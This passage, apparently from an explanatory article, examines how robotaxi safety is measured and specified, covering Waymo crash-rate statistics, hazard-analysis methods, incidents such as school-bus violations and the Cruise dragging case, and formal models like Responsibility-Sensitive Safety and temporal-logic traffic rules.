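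Waymo's observed rate of 0.74 deaths per 100 million miles is below the human rate, so these limits don't suggest that its cars are more dangerous than human drivers. But a fleet with exactly the human rate would average about three deaths over this distance, and would have a 43% chance of two or fewer.

### Which human drivers?

The result depends on the benchmark. The rate of 1.09 is a national figure that includes motorways, country roads and motorcycles. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on non-motorway roads in Waymo's cities, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate counts vehicles rather than deaths, so a fatal collision between two cars counts twice, but this is the right unit for a fleet that crashes mostly with other people's cars. At this rate, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles,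 and the chance of two or fewer falls from 43% to 6%.

That is close to the usual standard of 5%, but the two groups match only roughly. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Deaths are less likely at low speeds, so 2.2 may be too high for the streets where Waymo drives.

Injury benchmarks vary even more. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS use 1.27. Waymo raises its figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report, and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues make neither adjustment, and their area includes Oakland and other places around the bay. The allowance for unreported crashes explains a factor of about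 1.5, so most of the fivefold difference must come from where and how each group counted.

Waymo does better than human drivers even in the comparison least favourable to it. Waymo's own count for San Francisco, 0.67, includes every alleged injury, yet it is 47% below the IIHS figure for human drivers, which includes only crashes in police records. It is therefore much more certain that there is a reduction than how large it is.

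Human averages also include drunk and distracted drivers, and people in old cars. Teoh and colleagues point out that a lower crash rate than this average does not make a car "safe". Waymo cites an insurance study over 25 million miles in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. Newer cars therefore explain little of the difference. There is no similar figure for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive. Mileage can't settle whether a robotaxi should have to be safer than these drivers, because that depends on how much risk is acceptable.

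### Who caused the crashes?

All these counts include crashes that the robotaxi did nothing to cause. The newsletter Understanding AI examined 78 driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in another 24, someone drove into it from a different direction. It judged the blame mixed or unclear in four.

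Both known deaths occurred in crashes where the autonomous car was blameless. A fair comparison still has to count those crashes unless it also removes blameless crashes from the human benchmark, which includes crashes where careful drivers were hit from behind.

Researchers can instead compare how often a car hits other vehicles with how often they hit it. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) makes this comparison for driverless cars from all companies that report to the regulator. In the more serious rear-end crashes, these cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often per mile than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into Waymo's cars 40% less often, though that difference could be due to chance.

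Sudden or unnecessary braking could cause some of the remaining rear-end crashes, and company reports are a weak basis for ruling this out. Jang had a language model decide from the companies' descriptions which vehicle had hit the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model recognised only seven of these. Understanding AI and the IIHS researchers both relied on such descriptions.

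Crash counts also leave out some harm. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a motorway it was not qualified to use, near the Golden Gate Bridge, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. After more than two minutes, an SUV trying to get round it collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Nothing touched the Waymo, and the company's comparison includes only crashes in which its car made contact, because police data on human drivers are limited in the same way. A driving system that tends to stop in bad places could therefore cause crashes without raising its recorded crash rate.

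Many robotaxis also have nobody inside. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty car, so there were fewer people to injure. Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the difference between driverless and human-driven cars in how often a crash injures someone. Waymo replies that airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its reduction in crashes that set off an airbag is about as large as its reduction in crashes that injure someone.

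### New software, new cities, other companies

The formulas assume a constant failure rate, but the car and its surroundings change. Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions, arguing that safety researchers often group different versions of a technology and that recent miles make up most of the total. Its fleet had driven 170 million miles by December 2025, so more than a third of the 271 million miles come from the first half of 2026.

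Splitting the data by version would leave too few miles for each. A version that stayed on the road for four weeks would collect about 16 million miles. Even with no deaths, the upper limit on its death rate would be about 19 per 100 million miles, 17 times the human rate.

Zhao and colleagues give a possible reason for combining miles from different software versions. If a simple, unchanging safety subsystem catches most of the learned software's errors, the overall failure rate may stay roughly constant while the learned part changes. They treat this as a first approximation. For larger changes, they extend their method to two failure rates, one before the change and one after, and the assessor needs evidence from outside the mileage data to say how the two are related. The problem is worse after a fatal crash, because the developer may redesign the system in response and make the earlier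 miles less relevant.

A move to another city raises the same question. In Waymo's first results from Atlanta, which cover 8.6 million miles, the rate of crashes in which an airbag opened was 92% below the human benchmark. There were no crashes with serious injuries, but human drivers would have had only about two over that distance, and a fleet no safer than they are would have had a 15% chance of having none. None of the cities in the comparison gets much snow, so the data include almost no driving in snow. Teoh and colleagues warn that their result may not hold in places where Waymo starts operating later.

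Outsiders can't calculate crash rates for companies other than Waymo. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that American companies have to report crashes but not miles, and that only Waymo volunteers enough mileage data. According to Understanding AI, Tesla redacts most of the important information from its crash reports. The Chinese company Apollo Go has announced more than 118 million driverless miles, but the Chinese government publishes no crash data to compare with that mileage.

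Jang's method needs no mileage, so it can include the other companies, but it can't show how often any company's cars crash. When the dominant operator is excluded, the ratio of striking to struck cars in rear-end crashes is still low, at 0.14, but much less certain, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.45. Waymo's record can't be used to judge the other companies, as the case of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, shows. In 2023 one of its cars hit a woman whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. The company stopped driverless operation that October.

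### Evidence that comes after the decision

Waymo collected its 271 million miles after it had decided to remove the driver. By 2020, when it opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix, it had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on public roads. Even if nobody had died in those miles, they could only have shown that the death rate was below about 15 per 100 million miles, which is 14 times the human rate. Waymo had also simulated more than 10 billion miles, but simulated miles are only as reliable as the simulator.

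Developers could try to learn more from each mile by counting events that are more frequent than deaths. A popular choice is the disengagement, in which a human takes over from the driving system during a test. Zhao and colleagues consider disengagements useful for planning tests but unsuitable for safety claims. Takeovers may become rarer because the software has improved, or because the people supervising it have come to trust it too much. A company that has to publish the number also has a reason to reduce takeovers even if that doesn't make the car safer. Injuries are a better substitute, but a large reduction in injuries doesn't guarantee an equal reduction in deaths.

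Kalra and Paddock concluded in 2016 that it might not be possible to show that a car is safe before it is released. They recommended limited pilot services and regulations designed to change as evidence comes in. Waymo likewise uses its crash statistics to check safety after deployment. Before each release, it relies on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is safe enough.

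Waiting for certainty also does harm, because human drivers go on killing people in the meantime. Waymo cites a later RAND study which found that introducing automated cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. That argument assumes the cars are already slightly safer when they are released, and no company could have shown by test driving that its cars had a slightly lower death rate.

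## Which properties should be checked?

People who decide whether a car is safe enough can choose among several acceptance criteria. One is that the car should be safer than the average human driver, which crash statistics can help check. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 is stricter and requires the car to be as safe as a careful and competent driver. ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, so engineers have to judge each hazard separately. Koopman and others add that no group should be worse off. By that criterion, a fall in total deaths would not excuse a rise in pedestrian deaths.

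A car can meet one of these criteria and fail another. Suppose human drivers in a city kill six car occupants and four pedestrians over some distance, and robotaxis kill one occupant and five pedestrians over the same distance. The robotaxis are safer than the average driver, but pedestrians are worse off. Checking each group separately also takes more driving. About a seventh of the people killed on American roads in 2013 were pedestrians, so it would take about 1.9 billion miles without a pedestrian death to show that the car's pedestrian death rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

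American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights or extends its stop arm, a folding stop sign on its side, because children may be crossing. Waymo updated its software in November 2025 after several violations, and said it believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The Austin school district reported five more violations that month. Waymo's claim could still be true, because people often pass stopped school buses too, although a careful and competent driver would wait. When a Waymo illegally passed a stopped bus in Austin in January 2026, five other vehicles did the same, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB),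 which investigates accidents in the United States.

California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways in November 2026, although by the company's count they have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) quotes a state official who called the cars' repeated entries into construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo's recall documents list eleven incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury, so they didn't change the crash rate, but the state was judging what could happen to the workers.

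### From an accident rate to a braking distance

An accident rate is a property of a whole fleet over a long time, so engineers can't design a brake from it. Leahy and colleagues explain that, to meet a target such as fewer than one accident per million hours on major highways, engineers conventionally derive reliability requirements for the sensors, the control system and the actuators (the parts that steer and brake). Meeting all of these requirements must be enough to meet the target.

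Suppose, for example, that the only danger on the highway is stationary traffic ahead, and a car meets it once every two hours. That makes 500,000 encounters in a million hours, so the car must fail in fewer than one in 500,000 encounters. The engineers could allow sensing to fail once in a million encounters, and deciding and braking once in two million each. These allowances add up to one in 500,000. The total chance of failure can't exceed this sum, so the calculation holds even if the failures tend to happen together.

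Each part also needs a definition of failure. A car at speed v that takes a time t to perceive and decide, and then brakes at a rate a, has to detect the traffic at a distance of at least

v × t + v² / 2a

A vehicle travelling at 65 miles per hour needs 85 metres to stop if it takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. Its sensors must therefore report stationary vehicles from at least 85 metres away, which engineers can test. If a wet road reduces the braking to 4 metres per second squared, the stopping distance becomes 120 metres, and sensors that met the old requirement may fail the new one. The requirements for different parts therefore have to change together.

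The arithmetic depends on a complete list of dangers. A real highway also has debris, merging lorries and people changing tyres, and each needs a share of the same one-accident limit. Leahy and colleagues want research into how to verify that such a refinement is correct and complete. They also expect the approach to need changes for systems that interpret what they sense and plan their own actions.

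### Duties that used to belong to the driver

The maker of a conventional car doesn't have to specify how the car behaves around an ambulance, because the driver handles that. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) describes how this changes as tools take over more of the work. The user of a simple tool knows the rules for using it and can break them in an emergency. When nobody is driving, the machine has to follow the rules and decide whether to break one.

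Leahy and colleagues write that engineers have traditionally treated legality and ethics as non-functional requirements, which are qualities of the whole system that they address during design but don't verify. Whether an autonomous car obeys the law depends on what it decides in each situation, so these expectations have to become functional requirements, which state what the system must do and when. For example, "respect the emergency services" could become "when an ambulance approaches from behind, clear its path without entering a pedestrian crossing", which a tester can check in a simulator or on a track.

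This also widens the environment model. A vehicle should behave differently on the same stretch of road when a police officer is directing traffic, even if all the lane markings and other cars are in the same place. The model therefore has to include the officer's authority as well as position.

Exceptions make these properties harder to write. Fisher and colleagues give the example of briefly driving on the wrong side of the road to avoid a crash. They also compare a car that speeds by mistake, because it has the wrong speed limit in memory, with one that chooses to speed because this seems the only way to avoid an accident. The two cars may move identically, so a certifier may need to know why the car acted. Speeding to avoid an accident may still be illegal. When Fisher and colleagues wrote, German law did not allow drivers to break a speed limit even to save a life. A specification therefore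 needs to rank its properties so that it is clear which takes priority when two conflict.

### Two ways of finding hazards

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, treats an accident as a failure of control. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram showing who or what sends each command, who or what receives it, and what feedback comes back. For each command, they ask in which circumstances it would be unsafe to give it, withhold it, or start or end it at the wrong time. Finally, they look for what could cause each unsafe case and write properties that rule those causes out.

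Take a car approaching a crossing where pedestrians have priority. The loss is an injured pedestrian, and the hazard is that the car enters the crossing while someone is on it or stepping onto it. Remote staff advise the driving system, the driving system commands the brakes, and the sensors report back. For the command "brake", the four cases look like this:

| How the command is unsafe | At the crossing | Property |
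|---|---|---|
| Missing | The car does not brake for someone on the crossing | Brake for everyone on the crossing or about to step onto it |
| Harmful | The car brakes hard for someone who is only standing nearby, with a lorry close behind | Brake hard only if a collision is otherwise likely |
| Late | The car brakes when it can no longer stop in time | Start braking while the stopping distance is shorter than the distance left |
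| Ended too soon | The car moves off after the first pedestrian, and a child is following | Stay stopped until the crossing is clear |

Searching for causes produces further properties to check. The car might move off too soon because a parked van hides the child, because it is also following a rule against holding up traffic, or because a remote worker tells it that the crossing is clear. To address the first cause, the tracking software should assume that a person who has just disappeared behind a van is still there. The second requires a ranking of rules, and the third requires a limit on what remote staff can override. STPA can find these causes even though no part has broken, which is its main advantage over methods that start from component failures. However, it gives no probabilities, and it finds only the causes that the analysts think of.

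ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. It distinguishes an insufficient specification, where the designers never stated the right behaviour, from insufficient performance, where a sensor or algorithm can't do the job well enough. Engineers look for the circumstances that expose either weakness, which the standard calls triggering conditions. In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing the child minor injuries. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation. The triggering condition is a parked vehicle that hides a person, which suggests checking that the car drives slowly enough near a school at drop-off time to stop for anyone who may step out. If a child could appear 8 metres ahead, the distance formula above, with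 the same reaction time and dry-road braking, gives a limit of about 16 miles per hour.

ISO 21448 also sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. For known hazardous scenarios, engineers redesign the system or restrict where people may use it. They look for unknown hazardous scenarios through varied tests and road driving until they can argue that the remaining risk, including the risk from scenarios they haven't found, is acceptable.

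### A pedestrian away from a crossing

Accidents show what such analyses missed. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The NTSB reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was more than 100 metres away. Hard braking would have stopped the car in about 30 metres.

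The software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for pedestrians outside crossings. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had programmed it to do because of false alarms.

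The specification lacked the property that the car must yield to pedestrians wherever they are. The rule to keep a minimum distance from every object would have covered Herzberg however the software classified her. The safety operator was supposed to make up for what the specification left out, but she was looking at her phone. The NTSB gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor.

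### After a collision

The property "never collide" doesn't specify what a system should do after a collision. Leahy and colleagues note that researchers have done less work on what a system should do when the desired behaviour is no longer possible. The Cruise car that dragged a woman in San Francisco in October 2023 had a rule for this situation, but following it made her injuries worse. According to the recall report that Cruise filed that November, the software mistook the impact for a side collision and tried to pull over out of traffic while the woman was under the car.

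Pulling over is sensible after a scrape, since a stationary car in a traffic lane is a hazard too. The property was wrongly stated because it made the response depend on the type of collision, which the software could misidentify, and did not require the car to confirm first that nobody was underneath. Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise, concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without investigating. Cruise changed the software in 950 cars so that they stay stopped after such a collision.

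### School buses

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street towards a school bus that had its lights flashing and its stop arm out. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and along its other side while children were getting off, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). A specification that only required the car to stop would have been satisfied. The car also has to remain stopped, which in temporal logic is

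G ((stopped ∧ signals) → (stopped U ¬signals))

where "signals" means that the bus has its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

Waymo explained the cause of such incidents in its recall report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars not to impede priority vehicles, which include school buses. While a car waited for a bus, its software could determine that the car was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would move off. The feature caused no such incidents until a software release on 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users intend. The rules to wait for school buses and not to impede priority vehicles were each reasonable, but the software ranked them wrongly. In STPA's terms, the car ended a safe command too soon.

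The new software prioritized staying stopped over keeping out of the way, and all 3,067 affected vehicles had it by 17 November. The violation in Austin the following January was caused by a person's false input, not by a wrong property. The NTSB found that the Waymo had stopped correctly and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

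Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents known to NHTSA happened after Waymo finished installing the remedy. NHTSA is now examining whether the remedy was adequate. According to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026), Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026. Schools were closed for part of that time, and a lack of citations is weaker evidence than a lack of violations would be.

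### Emergency crews

In a July letter to developers of driverless cars, NHTSA (2026) complained of a clear pattern of interference with emergency crews. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Jonathan Morrison, the head of the agency, called this a "functional insufficiency", the term ISO 21448 uses for weaknesses in specification or performance. He rejected the excuse that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases".

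The letter names no companies or incidents, so outsiders can't tell in each case whether the property was missing or the car violated it. Waymo's school-bus recall report, however, shows that the company already had a rule against impeding priority vehicles, so its car probably violated a stated property when it blocked an ambulance on the way to a mass shooting in Austin. A police officer moved the car, and a spokeswoman for the ambulance service said the delay had no significant effect on patients, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026).

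Waymo can't solve the school-bus problem by deleting the rule about priority vehicles, because ambulances need it. Waymo also needs properties that cover people on foot. In November 2026 it recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles because they did not always stay stopped for a police officer's hand signals. Hogan points out in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that police sometimes need drivers to ignore the posted rules and follow an officer's instructions. For example, an officer may hold a car at a green light. An officer may also wave a car past a school bus that has broken down with its lights flashing, but the formula above would forbid the car to obey.

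### Can the list be complete?

The people most hopeful about completeness start from outcomes. A few losses, such as death, injury and damage, cover nearly everything people want to prevent and lead to a fairly short list of hazards. "Do not hit anything" applies to a loose horse as well as to a pedestrian, even if no engineer has thought of horses. The four cases above give this view some support. Learner drivers are taught about school buses, ambulances and people who step into the road, so a systematic analysis could have included all of them.

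Leahy and colleagues are more doubtful, because a designer cannot model aspects of the environment that nobody knows about. People expect a human driver to be reasonable in an unforeseen situation, but "reasonable" is very difficult to turn into requirements. A short list of losses does not solve this problem, since engineers still have to work out what "do not hit anything" requires of the cameras in fog or of the planner beside a police roadblock.

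How quickly engineers can find unlisted hazards by driving depends on how many kinds there are. If there are ten kinds and a car meets each once in a million miles, it meets an unlisted hazard once in 100,000 miles. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would see each kind about four times a week, and its engineers could soon list them all. If there are instead 100,000 kinds and a car meets each once in ten billion miles, it still meets an unlisted hazard once in 100,000 miles, but the fleet would need about 48 years, on average, to see any particular kind. Engineers who fixed every kind after its first appearance would remove only about 2% of the kinds in the first year. Koopman calls this second situation a heavy tail.

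A formula by the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good helps engineers tell which situation they are in. The chance that the next surprise is of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of surprises so far. If a fleet has recorded 1,000 surprises and 300 of them are the only one of their kind, the next one has about a 30% chance of being a new kind. The estimate depends on how people sort the events, such as whether they count a bus seen from a side street as a different kind from a bus seen head-on. It also assumes that the roads and the software stay the same.

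On this evidence, engineers can agree on a complete list of losses, but they can't show that the detailed properties beneath it are complete.

### What to do about the gaps

Developers add properties to the list while their cars are in use. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo's engineers found the school-bus fault while investigating a rise in the number of buses passed, and that the company describes recalls as "standard steps" in refining its technology. But adding a property may not be enough to prevent a fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes repeated entries into freeway construction zones partly to another wrong ranking, which gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. In June, Waymo changed the ranking and improved the cars' recognition of these zones. By October its cars were entering closed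 lanes again, and three more did so within days of another update on 6 November.

A car can also have a default for situations that no property covers, usually to slow down, stop and ask a remote worker. This works on a quiet street, but at the scene of a fire the stopped car may block the fire engine. The remote worker can also be wrong, as in the case of the school bus in Austin.

The remaining option is to keep the car away from conditions it can't handle. In the spring of 2026, Waymo found that its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads, according to its filing with the regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Until it had a permanent remedy, it tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps. For now, its remedy for closed freeway lanes is to stay off freeways. This approach works for floods and freeways because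 forecasts and maps show where they are, but not for emergency scenes, which may appear on any street after the car has set out.

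## How can safe driving be written as a formula?

To check a rule such as "keep a safe distance", we first need to define how many metres are safe. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a way to calculate the number. Its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas for five common-sense rules. Drivers should not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly, or insist on the right of way when someone else fails to give it. They should also take care where their view is limited, and avoid an accident whenever they can do so without causing another.

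### The safe following distance

Suppose two cars are in the same lane, the rear one travelling at speed v and the front one at speed u. In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as it can, at a rate B, just as the rear car is accelerating at its maximum rate a. The rear car needs a response time ρ before it starts to brake, and it is sure to brake at a rate of at least b. The safe distance is then

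d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B

or zero if this comes out negative. The first term is the distance the rear car covers during the response time at its original speed, and the second is the extra distance from accelerating. By the end of the response time its speed is v + aρ, so the third term is its braking distance from that speed. The last term is the front car's braking distance. It is subtracted because the front car also moves forward while it stops.

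Let both cars travel at 20 metres per second (45 miles per hour), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of up to 3 m/s², and a front car that brakes at up to 8 m/s². The result depends heavily on the rear car's brakes:

| Distance in metres | Rear car sure of 4 m/s² | Rear car sure of 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Response time at the original speed | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Extra from accelerating | 0.4 | 0.4 |
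| Braking from 21.5 m/s | 57.8 | 38.5 |
| Front car's braking distance | −25.0 | −25.0 |
| Safe distance | 43.2 | 23.9 |

The formula compares only where the two cars stop. This is enough if the front car can brake harder than the rear one. After their speeds become equal, the front car is slower, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped.

In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) found that the formula can fail when the rear car has the better brakes. Suppose a car that can always brake at 8 m/s² or more follows a lorry that can brake at no more than 4 m/s², both travelling at 20 m/s. The car needs much less room to stop, so the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But the car gains 2.4 metres on the lorry before its speed drops below the lorry's, so it would hit the lorry if it started less than 2.4 metres behind. Koopman and colleagues added a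 term to the formula for such cases.

### Why a car that obeys the rule doesn't hit the one in front

RSS also defines a proper response for the rear car when the distance becomes unsafe. During the response time, the car may accelerate at no more than a. After that, it must brake at a rate of at least b until the distance is safe again. If it stops while the distance is still unsafe, it must not start moving again.

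The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions uses induction over time, starting from a moment when the distance is safe. If the distance stays safe forever, there is no collision, because the gap has to become unsafe before it can reach zero. If it becomes unsafe, the car begins the proper response. The formula was derived for this situation, so the car has enough room to stop even if the front car brakes as hard as it can. The car continues the response until the distance is safe again, stopping and waiting if necessary. The same argument then applies to the next stretch of driving.

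In traffic, the car calculates its response to each nearby vehicle separately and applies the strictest limit on its acceleration. This works because none of the responses requires the car to speed up. If RSS required a car to accelerate when someone approached fast from behind, that could conflict with braking for the car in front. Similar formulas cover sideways movement, oncoming traffic and junctions. Two cars side by side are in danger only if both the lengthwise and sideways distances between them are unsafe.

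*Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (Roohi, Kaur and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues did all these proofs by hand, some only in outline, and assumed that each car knows the others' exact speeds at all times. Roohi and colleagues rewrote the basic rules precisely enough for a theorem prover and found several inconsistencies in the process. They knew of no automatic verification tool at the time that could express the problem. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later proved that controllers following RSS avoid collisions in a model of the cars' motion, and derived monitors that detect when the real situation no longer matches the model.

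### Who sets the numbers?

At 20 metres per second, a car covers a 43-metre gap in 2.2 seconds and a 24-metre gap in 1.2. If every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the safe distance, one lane carries about 1,500 cars an hour with the longer gap and 2,500 with the shorter one. A developer therefore has a reason to assume strong braking. But if the developer assumes 6 m/s² and the car brakes at only 4 m/s² on a wet road, the gap is 19 metres too short.

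The developer can measure its own car's brakes but cannot know how hard the car in front can brake. Koopman and colleagues note that most vehicles are not designed to brake harder than about 9.8 m/s², but that some on public roads probably can. If the front car in the example brakes at 9.8 m/s² instead of 8, a car following at 24 metres may hit it at about 7 metres per second. Assuming a very high value for B would prevent this, but in the extreme case every car would have to treat the one in front as already stationary. In the example, a car that can be relied on to brake at 4 m/s² would then need a gap of 68 metres.

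Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these values, because they determine what each driver may assume about the others. The values also determine who is to blame for a collision. Under RSS, a front car that brakes harder than B has broken the rules, even if its driver was braking for a child. If a company chose B itself, it would be deciding which of its cars' collisions count as someone else's fault.

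IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, lists the kinds of assumption that a safety model should make about other road users, such as how hard the vehicle ahead may brake, but it does not set the values. Two developers can therefore follow the standard and still build vehicles that keep very different distances from the vehicle ahead.

### Ice, hills and measurement error

Even with agreed values, the braking rate depends on the road. On level ground, a car can brake at no more than μg, where g is gravity (9.8 m/s²) and μ is the friction coefficient, which measures how well the tyres grip. On a downhill slope at an angle θ, the limit is

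g(μ cos θ − sin θ)

With a friction coefficient of 0.6, a 10% downhill slope reduces the braking limit from 5.9 to 4.9 m/s². On ice with a coefficient of 0.1, the same slope reduces it to zero, so the car can't stop and no following distance is long enough. Bends also reduce the limit, because the tyres use some of their grip to turn the car.

Koopman and colleagues calculated the following distance needed between two cars travelling at 25 metres per second when the front one can brake at up to 1 g. If the rear car can brake at 0.6 g or more, it needs 41 metres. On ice, where it can brake at only 0.05 g, it needs 695 metres. A car that always stayed 695 metres back would be useless in ordinary traffic, but staying only 41 metres back would be dangerous on ice. The two cars may even have different grip on the same stretch of road, for example if the front one is in a cleared wheel track and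 the other is slightly to one side.

Measurement error also weakens the proof. If the rear car in the first example measures the front car's speed as 20 metres per second when it is really 19, the calculated distance is 2.4 metres too short. A safety margin can cover typical errors, but a series of bad readings can exceed any fixed margin, so the proof holds only with some probability.

Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain into many small parts, called micro-ODDs. Intel supported their work as part of a project to test and improve RSS. One micro-ODD might be a flat, dry motorway at 54 to 56 miles per hour, and another a hill with patches of ice. Engineers prove the distance safe for the worst case within each part, and the car selects the part that fits its surroundings. When the temperature is near freezing, the car could switch to the settings for ice before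 it reaches a bridge. If a ball rolls into the street, it could switch to settings that allow for a child running after it. The proof is exact within each part, but the car can still select the wrong part.

Other researchers have changed the rules. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logical foundations, cites RSS+, which is meant to reduce risk before a situation becomes dangerous, and PURSS, which accounts for uncertain perception.

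### Never causing a collision

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following the RSS rules never causes a collision, and that there would be no collisions if everyone followed them. A car following the rules can still be in a collision, because when it is surrounded by other cars on a busy motorway, it can't stop one of them from driving into it.

Robotaxi crash counts don't measure compliance with RSS, because they include crashes that a car could suffer while complying perfectly, such as being hit from behind. RSS does require a car to take evasive action when someone else breaks the rules, but only if the manoeuvre wouldn't endanger anyone else.

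Sometimes nobody in a collision is responsible. Suppose a car is following another at a safe distance when the one in front swerves at the last moment, revealing a stationary vehicle. The following car can't stop in time. Under RSS, it was entitled to assume that the car in front was keeping its own safe distance, so it isn't to blame. The car that swerved broke the rules but wasn't in the collision.

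The example of hidden pedestrians shows how much RSS depends on its parameters. RSS lets a car assume that nobody will come out from behind a parked vehicle faster than a set speed. If that speed is a walking pace, a car that hits a running child is blameless under RSS, but raising it to a running pace means the car has to pass every parked van slowly. The proof holds for both values, so it can't help a regulator choose between them.

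### A traffic law in temporal logic

RSS starts from general principles of care, but cars must also obey each country's traffic laws. In 2020, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues translated German motorway rules into formulas in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*. They collected the relevant statutes, court decisions and legal commentary, and restated each rule in precise ordinary language that lawyers could check. They then defined each rule's terms mathematically and combined them into a formula.

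German law requires drivers to stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop if it brakes suddenly. But another car may cut in and make the gap too short through no fault of the driver behind. Maierhofer and colleagues therefore allow three seconds to restore the distance. With shortened names, their formula is

G ((same lane ∧ ahead ∧ ¬O₃ cut-in) → gap > d)

Here "cut-in" is true at the moment the other vehicle starts to cut in, and O₃ means "at some time in the last three seconds". The formula must hold for every other vehicle within sensor range. The distance d comes from the same reasoning as in RSS, but without the terms for acceleration during the response time.

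Many terms in the law are vague, and the formulas need a number for each:

| Term | Meaning in the formulas |
|---|---|
| Congestion | At least three vehicles ahead in the lane, each at 10 km/h or less |
| Slow-moving traffic | The same, at 30 km/h or less |
| Only slightly faster than the lane to the left | Less than 20 km/h faster |
| Abrupt braking on an empty road | Harder than 2 m/s² |

The researchers present these values as parameters that users can change, and the choice greatly affects the safe distance. To calculate it, they assumed a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 10 m/s² for the rear car and 10.5 m/s² for the front one. With both cars at 20 metres per second, this gives a distance of 7 metres, less than a sixth of the 43 metres in the RSS example.

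Even so, many human drivers broke the rules. Maierhofer and colleagues applied eight rules to recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, with each recording lasting several seconds. About 63% of the vehicles kept the safe distance throughout, 78% kept to the speed limit, and only 37% obeyed all eight rules. Every vehicle passed the rules on stopping, on turning round or reversing, and on leaving room for emergency vehicles in a jam, but those situations didn't occur in the recordings. The results show that a car obeying the law exactly will drive differently from most of the traffic around it.

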